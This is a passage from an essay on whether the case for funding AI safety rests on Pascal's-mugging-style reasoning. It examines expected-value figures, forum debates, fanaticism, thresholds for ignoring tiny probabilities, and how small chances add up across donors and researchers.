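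Salamon then divided the benefit by the cost. A reader quoted her under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." One person replied that a rough calculation with a result like that is probably wrong. Another said they would donate if the claim was true.

The claim of eight lives saved per dollar relies on neither a tiny probability nor a vast future, though critics have treated it as a plain case of Pascal's mugging. A 7% chance of saving the 7 billion people alive is worth 490 million lives in expectation, which at eight lives per dollar implies a total cost of about $60 million. The talk mentioned future generations only as an extra benefit. If the estimate is absurd, it is because nobody had good grounds for thinking that $60 million of work had a 7% chance of saving the world.

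Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust. When critics revived the figure some years later, she said that her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen but was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

The discussion that followed the talk is more relevant to the charge. In the thread under *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky's critic complained that the talk's defenders had started with a 30% chance that current work would be decisive, then said the number didn't matter when they couldn't defend it. That would be a shift to Pascalian reasoning. At least one exchange from the time was more careful. A reader who thought even unlimited funding could reduce existential risk by only about 1% wondered whether such a small effect was worth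 acting on. The person who answered first disputed the estimate as too low, and only then added that there was a lot to gain even if it was right.

### What supporters told Karnofsky and Matthews

Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's remark in 2013 that many readers of LessWrong accepted arguments like the mugger's. He was "pretty sure a supermajority" of the forum would refuse to pay the mugger. Another participant proposed testing this by claiming to have hidden godlike powers, offering people an unimaginably large reward in exchange for their savings, and seeing who accepted.

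Hardly anyone would accept the stranger's offer, but refusing it doesn't show that a person rejects Pascalian reasoning when choosing charities, which was Karnofsky's subject. A person can dismiss a stranger who claims magic powers and still give to a research institute because even a tiny chance of success would be worth it. Someone in the thread made roughly this point by citing the figure of eight lives per dollar.

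Karnofsky gave more detail three years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Between 2007 and 2011, most of the MIRI supporters he met seemed to agree with him that its plans were unrealistic. They told him to support it anyway because "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. He also wrote that MIRI itself consistently opposed such arguments.

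This is probably the best evidence for the charge. It comes from memory and covers only the people Karnofsky met. But by 2016 he had come to think that AI was an outstanding cause and that MIRI had improved, so he had little reason to make its supporters look foolish.

Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, heard the same thing at the movement's 2015 conference on Google's campus. He reported in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with AI risk. When he expressed doubts, the common response was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews objected that this logic could defend just about anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints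 the passage with approval.

Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, answered that MIRI had disowned such arguments years earlier, and that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, never as advice. Carey also thought Matthews had confused being unsure with being sure of failure. Matthews had doubted whether AI could become dangerous and whether anyone could do anything about it. Carey argued that someone who is merely unsure about such questions should assign probabilities nearer to 50% than to one in 10¹⁵.

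A commenter who had been at the conference replied that Matthews had reported what attendees told him and had never accused MIRI of anything. The commenter had heard the same thing from attendees. Carey then conceded that some attendees probably found arguments from sheer scale persuasive. If the arguments annoyed even people who went to the conference, he said, it was probably time to stop using them. Several other effective altruists wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people in the movement should take Matthews's criticisms seriously.

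The blogger Scott Alexander was less willing to give up the argument. Matthews had asked how anybody could know whether giving $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁷ or by one part in a number with dozens more zeros. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, the first would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the second practically none. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander (2015) counted the zeros in the smaller probability and got one in 10⁶⁶, which he said nobody should ever use. To show how small it is, he imagined that just as a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite strikes, and terrorists blow up the building below. A newspaper reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander estimated that all of these events together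 are ten times more likely than one in 10⁶⁶.

Alexander has a good point about made-up numbers, but it doesn't help with the charge of Pascalian reasoning. He began the post by disowning Bostrom's argument, saying that it is on shaky philosophical ground and that the AI risk movement neither depends on it nor uses it often. He ended the same post by defending it, saying that people have to stretch their credulity to find numbers for which it fails. That is true only because 10⁵² lives make up for almost any odds, including one in 10¹⁷, which is ten times smaller than the odds in the story about the forgotten gun.

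### The dispute over Bostrom

Later in 2015, Wiblin asked people in a forum post to stop dismissing AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, because most people who work on it think they have a real chance of affecting the outcome. A commenter asked how else anyone could respond to a "Bostrom-style" argument, and said that most arguments they had encountered for work on existential risk were of that kind. *The New Yorker* had just printed Bostrom's comparison between a minuscule reduction in existential risk and billions of lives today.

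A commenter, apparently Wiblin, replied that Bostrom denied having put the argument to the journalist that way. Someone else pointed out that the journalist had taken it from one of Bostrom's papers, and that a couple of people had heard Bostrom say something similar at the conference. The first commenter conceded that people, including Bostrom, had made the argument in the past, but said it was neither the main nor the best reason to do the work. Another participant thought it was the strongest argument in one sense, since nothing else has such far-reaching implications.

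The critics were right that Bostrom, the cause's best-known academic, had published the comparison. They weren't attacking a straw man, even though nobody in the thread showed that he thought the real chances were anywhere near that low. One person guessed that he would put the chance of success for AI safety work as a whole above 1%.

### Objections from Masrani and Thorstad

Later critics paid more attention to where the philosophers' numbers come from. In 2020, Vaden Masrani, co-host of the podcast *Increments*, attacked an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In one of the draft's examples, a donor has $10,000 to give. Spending it on bednets would save about three lives. Spending it on preventing a repressive world government would save 100 lives in expectation, and spending it on AI safety would save 100,000, assuming 10¹⁵ people are still to come.

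Masrani objected that an expected value calculation treats numbers the authors made up as just as good as researchers' careful measurements of what bednets do. He also said that the donor could have kept buying bednets if the authors had assumed only ten trillion future people. That is true of the world government example, which would then save one life. But AI safety would still save 1,000, so it would save more lives than bednets whether there were a quadrillion future people or ten trillion. That comparison depends much more on the assumption that $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by 0.001%.

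He also thought that probabilities make no sense when there are infinitely many possible futures. If a row of alternating black and white balls goes on forever, someone can rearrange it so that two of every three balls seem to be black, or four of every five. Counting possibilities therefore can't determine a probability, but there may still be one. The number of coin tosses it takes to get heads also has infinitely many possible values, and their probabilities are easy to calculate.

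Unlike Matthews, Masrani based his charge of inconsistency on MacAskill's first book, which had told readers to rely on evidence and data when trying to do good. Masrani thought MacAskill had since neglected the data. A longtermist can reply that nobody can run a trial on human extinction, and that refusing to guess would mean ignoring the subject, which in effect assumes that the chance of helping is close to zero.

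The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that longtermists overstate how long humanity is likely to last. According to *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to one of his papers, part of his argument is that small risks add up over a long future. A billion years contains a million periods of 1,000 years. If the risk of extinction in each is 0.001%, the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 22,000.

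Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, examines what he calls "the nontrivial probability gambit". His example is from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. If so, it hardly matters that a theory with a 99% chance of being right implies that the stakes are low. One per cent is not a Pascalian probability, but the same reasoning works at one in a million if the stakes are ten thousand times larger, and Tarsney's model reached its most dramatic result from a future with a one-in-a-trillion probability. Anyone who reasons this way and also rejects Pascal's mugging needs to explain where the reasoning stops applying.

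### When high risk makes the future smaller

The reader who objected to Brennan's post combined these two worries, arguing that a vast future is improbable and that a high risk of extinction makes it more so. If AI is a one-time danger, it lowers the probability only modestly. But if every century carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁷. Someone who believes in both high risk and astronomical value therefore needs a reason to think the danger will end. One possible reason is that an AI with good goals could protect humanity from later dangers, but that claim is also speculative and has its own probability.

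Suppose we drop that claim and assume that every century has the same risk of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth 10 billion lives. If the risk is 10%, humanity can expect nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to ten. If the risk is 50%, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from one to two. The gain is one century, or 10 billion lives, in both cases, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and these two effects cancel exactly.

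One century is far less than astronomical, but it may be enough. Suppose also that AI is the source of all the risk and that, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes. The money is then worth 1% of a century, or 100 million lives, at $10 each. Bednets cost about $4,000 for each life they save. The share of the benefit that comes after this century falls from nine-tenths with a 10% risk to one-tenth with a 90% risk, so a pessimist's case for AI safety is mostly about people who live in this century.

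### How well the replies work

Defenders of the movement can point out that the two sides are mostly different people. Yudkowsky wrote against the mugger for an audience of programmers and science fiction readers, and Wilkinson defended fanaticism in a philosophy journal. Two people can recommend the same charity for incompatible reasons without either being inconsistent. This answers the charge against most of the named writers, but it doesn't help someone who uses both arguments, as Alexander did. It also doesn't answer Brennan's reader, since Yudkowsky said that existential risk dominates the rest of philanthropy because of future galaxies. A high chance of catastrophe is no evidence that people will ever live in those galaxies.

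A second reply is that fanaticism may be sufficient for longtermism without being necessary. One forum commenter argued that if there could be 10³⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk would be worth it even at absurdly low odds, but that the field is so neglected that a career in it should have a far better chance of success. A fanatic and an anti-fanatic could then agree that AI safety is worth working on.

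Fanaticism isn't sufficient either, because the real future may not be large enough. The claim that it isn't necessary is stronger. At $10 a life, a society could fund AI safety without believing in a vast future, so the objection from Brennan's reader doesn't apply. But this reply depends on the estimate that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes, which longtermists support only with their own judgment. If the true figure is one in a million, the same money saves 10,000 lives at $100,000 each. In that case, bednets are better unless the future lasts much longer than a few centuries.

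At that point, people are tempted to say that the work would be worth doing even if the chance were tiny. A participant in the 2015 dispute, again apparently Wiblin, called this "a fallback position" for use against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. He didn't recommend it, and preferred to argue that people can probably solve the problem. But he understood the temptation, and he wasn't sure it is always right to reject a Pascal's mugging.

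A person who says they reject Pascalian reasoning can't fall back on it, even though fallback arguments are legitimate in general. A lawyer can argue that the client wasn't there, and that if he was, he acted in self-defense. The Pascalian fallback is also the weakest reply to Brennan's reader, because when the chance of success is tiny, the argument depends on a vast future more than any other argument for AI safety does. An advocate who retreats to it because catastrophe looks almost certain is relying on a vast future when one is least likely.

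Nanda's argument avoids the problem by leaving out the vast future. Nanda, who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, works on AI safety but does not identify as a longtermist, and cares significantly more about people alive now than those in the distant future. The argument requires only that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that diseases, engineered or natural, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. Nanda's own estimate for AI is 10% to 20%. People can find such numbers alarming without accepting expected value theory, since most people want bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1%.

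Carey had made a similar argument that looks slightly further into the future. If each of the next dozen generations counts for only a tenth as much as everyone alive today, together they still count for more. Neither argument depends on there being 10⁵² future people, and a high risk of extinction makes Nanda's argument stronger.

They lose some of the claim that AI work does *more* good than other causes. In the comments, one reader supposed that $100 billion would raise humanity's chance of avoiding extinction by 0.1%. Over seven generations of 8 billion people, that would save 56 million lives at about $1,780 each, compared with about $4,500 for a good malaria programme. The reader thought the estimate was so uncertain that the two costs were in the same range. If only people alive today count, the cost rises to $12,500 per life, more than the malaria programme's. Another commenter thought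 $10 billion would reduce the risk by the same amount, which lowers the cost for people alive today to $1,250 per life.

So the ranking depends on how much the money achieves, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten or more. Another commenter said that longtermism might be necessary to show that AI is the most important problem rather than just a very important one. *Post 45* concedes much of this. Nanda thinks it is reasonable to accept the argument and still believe that global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem, and says that longtermism's moral claims may matter much more to people who reject the probabilities. Leaving out the vast future also doesn't change the fourth claim, because one donor's chance of making the difference is just as small when only 8 billion lives are at stake.

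### Why fanatics work on AI safety and not on infinite payoffs

People who accept fanaticism face the opposite complaint. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is worth more than a sure good, a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating infinitely many happy lives should be worth more than both. One forum user asked why a consistent fanatic wouldn't spend a career looking for ways to create infinitely large baby universes. Masrani made a finite version of the complaint, arguing that anybody could invent a class of "super x-risks" with even higher stakes and then use the longtermists' own argument to divert money from existential risk.

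Expected value can't rank options that each have some chance of an infinite payoff, just as it can't rank rival gods in Pascal's wager. A fanatic could instead rank options by how likely they make an infinite payoff, and use finite benefits only to break ties. AI safety might still rank first, but the number of people who could live in the galaxy would no longer be the reason.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing civilization is best placed to look for infinite payoffs, which gives the fanatic a reason to protect civilization first. Nobody knows today which of these payoffs are possible, and a flourishing civilization would have time to find out. The suggestion is plausible, and it would explain why fanatics and ordinary longtermists support the same work. But it is also very convenient, and it leaves open when the search should begin.

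Some fanatics would refuse to pay the mugger because they think the money has better uses. A participant in the 2013 exchange argued that realistic evidence could never rule out enormous payoffs altogether, but could easily show that paying a man who has just tried to rob you is a poor way to get them, so even someone who wants to maximize total happiness should keep the money for a better use. Another participant added that a second mugger might turn up and make glowing letters appear in the air to prove his powers, and you would have nothing left to give him if you had paid the first. These are good reasons not to pay, and they are consistent with fanaticism, but they don't establish that AI safety is the better use of the money.

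One commenter proposed that a person's probabilities should fall faster than the mugger's promises rise. If a promise ten times as large is always less than a tenth as likely to be true, larger promises have less expected value. The commenter first suggested that this follows because probabilities must add up to one, but they can do so without falling fast enough. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the mugger can deliver 4 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 16, a 1/8 chance of 64, and so on. These probabilities add up to one, but each possibility has twice the expected value of the one before. When someone else pointed out that nothing guarantees that probabilities fall fast enough, the commenter agreed and claimed only that some people who maximize expected value could be safe from muggers.

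Others accept part of the conclusion. One forum user found the arguments for fanaticism very strong and thought that paying the mugger might be right, though it seemed a bit ridiculous. The user described effective altruists as fanatical up to a point, since many prefer the long-term future to proven charities but would not give in to a mugger. Alexander wanted people to consider trusting the math when the result is strange, but he gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk. He said he couldn't justify the exception and made it to preserve his sanity.

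## Whether the chance of making a difference is too small to act on

A high chance of catastrophe means that there is a lot to prevent, but it doesn't show that any particular person can prevent it. Thornley, a philosopher who has also defended longtermism, made this point in April 2026 with a story about a coin that God will flip to decide whether everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads, which would save everyone, in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion (a made-up, enormous number), but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. Handing over your wallet would therefore save ten people from hell in expectation, which is worth much more than a wallet, but you would still refuse.

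As one commenter noted, the story works just as well with an asteroid in place of God. Few people would pay a stranger in an alley to deflect an asteroid, even if it had a 50% chance of hitting Earth.

Thornley concludes that anyone who defends work on AI safety has to argue that people can avert the catastrophe. A commenter on LessWrong replied that advocates who cite a high chance of catastrophe are usually talking about what society or the US government should do, and assume that a large effort could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for governments, but had mostly heard people cite the high chance of catastrophe to reassure individuals who worried that they were falling for a Pascal's mugging. For one individual, Thornley wrote, the step from "catastrophe is likely" to "you can avert it" is "way too doubtful to leave implicit".

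Thornley thinks that individuals have a good enough chance anyway. Readers of the post are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them through a chain of other people. Thornley argues that their chance is therefore far better than one in a bajillion. It surely is, but it could still be tiny. If each of the four steps has a one-in-ten chance of working, and a president persuaded at the end of the chain has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe as a result, the reader's chance is one in a million. Another commenter thought the chain could be much shorter, because politicians and their staff readily meet educated people who might become donors.

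### One researcher and one donor

Wiblin gave more definite numbers in the 2015 forum post that asked people to stop calling AI safety a Pascal's mugging. He offered them as an example of what someone in the field might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
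- Five suitable people who start today and work on the problem for their whole careers would raise the odds of solving it by 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team's chance of making the difference is then

10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03%,

and each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. As a check on the last input, Wiblin noted that the field was so small that five more people would increase the total effort by a fifth.

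A chance of 1 in 17,000 is lower than the 1 in 10,000 that Yudkowsky called impractical to build a life around. Even the whole team's chance, about 1 in 3,300, is lower than the 1 in 2,000 that he said was too low for him to take on a long-term project. He could still approve of the work, because he applies his rule to a whole line of effort rather than to each person's share, and on Wiblin's numbers the whole effort could have up to a 3% chance of success.

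The figure for one researcher changes a lot with the inputs. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly certain this century would multiply it by almost ten, to around 1 in 1,700, which is higher than either of Yudkowsky's figures. Growth in the field lowers it. If the same five people joined a field a hundred times larger and their contribution shrank in proportion, each would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance. Wiblin's calculation also leaves out that somebody nearly as good might have taken the job.

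Most donors have a much smaller chance of making a difference than a researcher does. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, a $10,000 gift has one chance in ten billion of averting catastrophe. That is partly because the gift is small, but their figures also give a researcher's career a much lower chance than Wiblin's do. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year for 40 years, or $8 million, their figures give that career about one chance in 12.5 million, which is 750 times smaller than Wiblin's 1 in 17,000. A factor of 30 comes from their 0.1% chance of catastrophe, compared with Wiblin's 3% chance that superintelligence arrives and the problem is solvable. The remaining factor of 25 comes from the cost of a similar 1% improvement, which would be $40 million for Wiblin's team but is $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

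They meant their figures to be conservative. One forum commenter knew of nobody working to prevent catastrophe, except perhaps Yudkowsky and Soares, who thought that $1 billion would lower the risk by only one in 100,000. But even on Wiblin's figures, $10,000 pays for only an eight-hundredth of a career and has about a one in 13 million chance of making a difference. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan says that people mostly confuse themselves with chances below about one in a billion. Wiblin's estimate for a $10,000 gift is above that level, and their estimate is below it.

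### How small chances add up

The usual reply is that contributing a small share to a large effort isn't Pascalian, because many such shares add up to a substantial chance. A LessWrong commenter defended this by changing the alley story. In the new version, there are a bajillion acts that require sacrifice, each with a one-in-a-bajillion chance of getting everyone into heaven, and doing all of them is certain to work. Refusing each act because its chance is tiny would send everyone to hell.

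Suppose a million people can each hand over a wallet containing $100. Each wallet has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and all of them together are certain to save 10 million people from hell. The group would pay $100 million, or $10 per person saved. But if they all ignored one-in-a-million chances, they would keep their wallets and 10 million people would go to hell.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues, partly on similar grounds, that longtermism survives even if people ignore small probabilities. According to a plain-language *Summary* of the paper, she imagines an asteroid about to hit Earth and many possible defenses, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If each defense had an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid, launching five million of them would have a more than 99% chance of stopping it. But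 someone who considered them one by one and ignored such small chances would launch none.

In both stories, the whole effort is very likely to work. Adding up each person's share only gives the whole effort's chance of success, so the reply doesn't help if that chance is itself minute. The reply also assumes that other people contribute, so it doesn't apply to a lone researcher in a field that nobody else will ever join. Extra work must also have some chance of deciding the outcome. Wiblin thought the safety problem might turn out to be imaginary, fairly easy, a close call or almost impossible, and extra effort matters most if it is a close call.

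A reader in another forum discussion doubted that small contributions to preventing extinction count. Everyone who works on climate change can make it a little milder, but humanity either survives or doesn't, so a contribution matters only if it pushes the total effort past some threshold. This is true, but nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that making AI safe takes some number of hours of research, and that every number up to ten million is equally likely. Each hour then has a one-in-ten-million chance of being the one that reaches the threshold. Someone else in the discussion compared this to buying less chicken. Buying one less chicken usually changes nothing, but occasionally it leads a producer to cut production by a large batch.

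Greaves and MacAskill think a small gift is more likely to exceed its proportional share of a large programme's benefits than to fall short of it, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first and later money achieves less.

It is harder to explain why one donor should care about the total. A reader of the *Summary* objected that people who judge actions by their results should look only at what their own choice changes, and one donor's gift doesn't change whether other people give. Kosonen discusses two answers. One is that people should follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, but the reader replied that nobody gets to choose everyone else's rule. The other is that a donor's decision to give is evidence that thousands of similar people will give too. The reader found this plausible but doubted that it would matter enough, unless the universe is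 large enough to contain vast numbers of people facing the same decision.

The objection seems right, because belonging to a large group doesn't make a donor's own chance any bigger. But the stories do show that ignoring tiny chances is a bad policy for a group, which is awkward for people who want to refuse the mugger. Someone who multiplies every chance by its payoff, however small the chance, doesn't need to mention the group, because each wallet is already worth ten people in expectation. But the same reasoning seems to favor paying a single mugger who offers the same odds and stakes. The commenter who changed the alley story admitted in a footnote that one could extend the argument that far, but thought it was clearer when many acts were available.

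A decision-maker who controls the whole budget doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. A government with $1 billion to spend, for example, can compare funding the whole programme with funding none of it.

### Voting, muggers and asteroids

Voting is the standard example of a small chance that people act on. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election looks. With 10 million voters, that is between one in 10 million and one in a million. Suppose the better party would make each of 20 million people $1,000 better off. If the chance is one in 10 million, a vote for that party has an expected value of a hundredth of a cent to the voter and $2,000 to the population. The adding-up reply fits this case very well, because the voters together are certain to decide the election.

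But people may vote for other reasons. A commenter on Thornley's post argued that everyone who votes helps keep democracy going, even if their vote doesn't change the result. Another pointed out that the size of a majority affects what parties do afterwards. These benefits don't depend on casting the deciding vote, so a high turnout doesn't prove that people will act on a one-in-10-million chance. The first commenter also rejected a comparison with cancer research, arguing that the field makes several real breakthroughs every year and a researcher at a leading institution has a decent chance of contributing to one.

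The reply doesn't help the mugger. If the man in the alley has no magic powers, giving him a second wallet achieves no more than giving him the first. Paying different muggers would hardly be better. If all eight billion people alive each paid a different mugger, and every mugger had an independent one-in-10-quadrillion chance of having the powers, the chance that any of them did would be less than one in a million. In fact the chances aren't independent, because the main doubt is whether magic exists at all.

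AI safety shares some of this problem. Whether AI can be made safe in time depends partly on facts that adding more people can't change, and if it can't be, ten thousand careers achieve as little as one. That is why Wiblin's figures cap the whole effort's chance of making a difference at 3%, however many people join.

Even the whole programme of finding the remaining large asteroids has only about one chance in 300 billion of averting extinction. Kosonen calculates that a $10,000 gift to asteroid detection has one chance in 33,000 trillion of doing so, which is about a third of the chance that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

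| Act | Chance that it makes the difference | Chance for the whole effort |
|---|---|---|
| One vote among 10 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Certain to decide the result |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion |
| $10,000 for finding asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 1 in 300 billion |
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Hardly any higher if many people pay |

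Anyone who thinks asteroid detection is sensible but paying the mugger is not needs another way to distinguish them. A comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, apparently by Chappell, suggests looking at the evidence behind the probability. Astronomers have counted asteroids and can model their orbits, so if good models gave a new tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, Chappell would accept the figure and act on it. He would call a tiny probability Pascalian only if somebody had more or less made it up and it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

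This describes well what seems wrong with the mugger, but it offers little reassurance to people who work on AI, because the estimates for AI safety are mostly personal judgment. The asteroid figure also depends partly on guesses about whether people would survive an impact. Another commenter imagined multiplying five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were ten times too high, the answer would be 100,000 times too high. The post's author, Gregory Lewis, answered that people should reduce the estimate to allow for such doubts, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then treat the reduced figure like any other probability.

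### Risks of one in a million

Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, wrote the post for people who say things like "I only think this risk is 1 in 1,000, so working on it means falling for Pascal's wager". He answers that a smaller risk makes the work less valuable but doesn't make it Pascalian, because people routinely guard against risks of one in a million.

Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Airlines nevertheless use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots practice for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Each precaution prevents only some of the crashes, so its own effect is even smaller. Lewis notes that people admire pilots who prepare carefully for an emergency they will probably never see. Engineers and inspectors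 work to prevent building collapses, which may happen about once per million buildings per year. He also mentions the search for asteroids, and puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is one in a million or higher. He leaves open whether different rules apply to much smaller chances, such as one in 10⁶⁰, and says that one in 10¹⁰ already "seems reasonably pascalian". Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that same chance for a $10,000 donor.

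The asteroid example mixes up two probabilities that Thornley distinguishes. The chance of an impact is roughly one in a million, while the chance that the search prevents extinction is hundreds of thousands of times smaller. A commenter on the post made the same general point, that people may worry less about whether the danger is real than about whether they can do anything about it.

The comparison with flying has a different problem, which is that airlines make millions of flights a year. At 10 million flights a year, a precaution that prevents one crash in every 10 million flights saves about one airliner a year, so it is nearly certain to save at least one over a decade or two. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a person who works to prevent extinction doesn't get millions of attempts.

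The same goes for everyday precautions. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which would add up to about one in five for someone who did it every day for 80 years. One commenter proposed that people who want to ignore small probabilities should first add up the effects of all their future choices. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%, so wearing a seat belt every time could easily matter even to someone who ignores anything below 1 in 1,000 over a lifetime. But that person could still consider Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 too small, because it already covers a whole career.

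Looking both ways also takes almost no effort, while a career takes decades. The same commenter said that Pascal's original wager would still feel Pascalian at a 1% chance, because it would take up so much of a person's life. Lewis would say that this is a question of whether the benefit justifies the sacrifice, and that if some airline precautions are excessive, it is because their benefits are too small for what they cost, not because the probabilities are below some limit. His examples are strong evidence against the view that one in a million is always too small to act on, but much weaker evidence against applying a cut-off to a lifetime of choices.

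### Why a fixed cut-off is unstable

A fixed cut-off can give different answers depending on whether a person applies it to, for example, a single act, a lifetime or a whole programme. Suppose a foundation ignores chances below one in a million and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. If its board votes once on a $1 billion programme, the chance of success is one in 100,000, and the programme clears the cut-off. If the board votes separately on the same projects as a thousand grants of $1 million, each grant's chance is one in 100 million, and they all fall below it.

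Combining projects can have the opposite effect. The asteroid search fails on its own by a factor of 300,000. If the foundation combines it with the AI programme in a single $2.2 billion package, the package passes, although including the search hardly changes the package's chance of success.

Proposed thresholds have this problem too. Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day and most people ignore it. But over a year, that daily risk adds up to a 3.6% chance of death, which most people would take seriously. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, proposed 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. The chance that Wiblin's single researcher makes a difference is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's, while the chance for the team of five is above both.

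Kosonen raises the same difficulty about how to describe a risk. According to the *Summary*, she points out that extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is improbable enough to ignore, while extinction from a pandemic this century is not. Anyone can make a risk look negligible by describing it narrowly enough, and there is no agreed rule for how specific the description should be.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a theory of how people should decide should not include a threshold for ignoring small risks. In their view, following such a rule either means ignoring things people shouldn't ignore, even a certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people with limited time and information. For example, if a factory's fumes will definitely kill one of its million neighbors, and nobody knows which, each neighbor has a one-in-a-million risk.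 A regulator who ignored risks of that size would treat the factory as harmless. Adding up all the related risks first would avoid this mistake, but people rarely know what all of them are.

Lewis noticed the problem and revised his threshold, suggesting that a risk is large enough if it comes to at least one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". The $10,000 donor would then pass as part of a $1 billion programme. But whether a donation passes depends on which ways of grouping are reasonable, and someone who wanted to fund the asteroid search could claim that "preventing extinction" is a natural group.

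Using a person's whole lifetime is less arbitrary, but it treats rich and poor donors differently. A billionaire who gives $1 billion to AI safety passes the cut-off at one in 100,000. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each to the same projects, each of them fails. Yudkowsky's choice of the whole programme avoids this, though people can still disagree about where one programme ends and another begins. Expected value theory doesn't need a unit, because a thousand equal shares of a benefit are together worth as much as the whole. Anyone who adopts a cut-off has to give up this advantage.

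### When the work might raise the risk

The calculations so far assume that work on AI safety either helps or does nothing. A commenter on Thornley's post thought this was the main flaw in the comparison with the alley, where the worst the stranger can do is keep the wallet. Many people in AI safety believe that some respected projects in the field are making catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as of preventing one.

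The net reduction in risk can be much smaller than either the chance of averting catastrophe or the chance of causing it. Suppose one of Wiblin's researchers has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of averting catastrophe and a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing it. The difference is about 1 in 100,000, and if the second estimate is a little too low, the career raises the risk overall. In that case, the adding-up reply counts against the career, because many small increases in risk also add up.

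One of Lewis's readers proposed treating an argument as a Pascal's mugging whenever it supports the opposite action equally well. In the reader's example, a prophet who has never been wrong predicts that a country will probably explode, killing everyone. The only way to save it is for all the adults to stamp the correct foot at once. If they all stamp the other foot, the country will explode immediately, and nobody knows which foot is correct. A campaign to stamp the left foot is therefore as likely to kill everyone as to save them, even though the danger is real and the chance of making a difference is high. The reader thought that further research could still be worthwhile, such as asking the prophet which foot to stamp.

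Greaves and MacAskill accept that the distant effects of trivial choices, such as whether to go shopping, are so unpredictable that the good and bad possibilities cancel out. They think AI safety is different because the people working on it are trying to make AI safer, and it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that they are no more likely to succeed than to do harm. That is reasonable for the field as a whole, but a donor can't use it to identify the projects that are at least as likely to do harm as to help. Someone who accepts fanaticism could fund a project only very slightly more likely to help than to do harm, provided the stakes were high enough. Someone who ignores probabilities below a cut-off would have to apply it to the difference between those two chances, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of success.

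## How funders say they treat small probabilities

Holden Karnofsky probably did more than anyone else to shape how Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI risk work, explains its decisions. He first warned donors against rough estimates of enormous benefits, but later defended grants that would probably fail. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and then led Open Philanthropy, which he left in April 2024. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

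### Karnofsky's discount for rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply guesses together and treat the answer as the expected value of a donation. Some of them thought that "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to prioritize charities working to prevent human extinction over all others.

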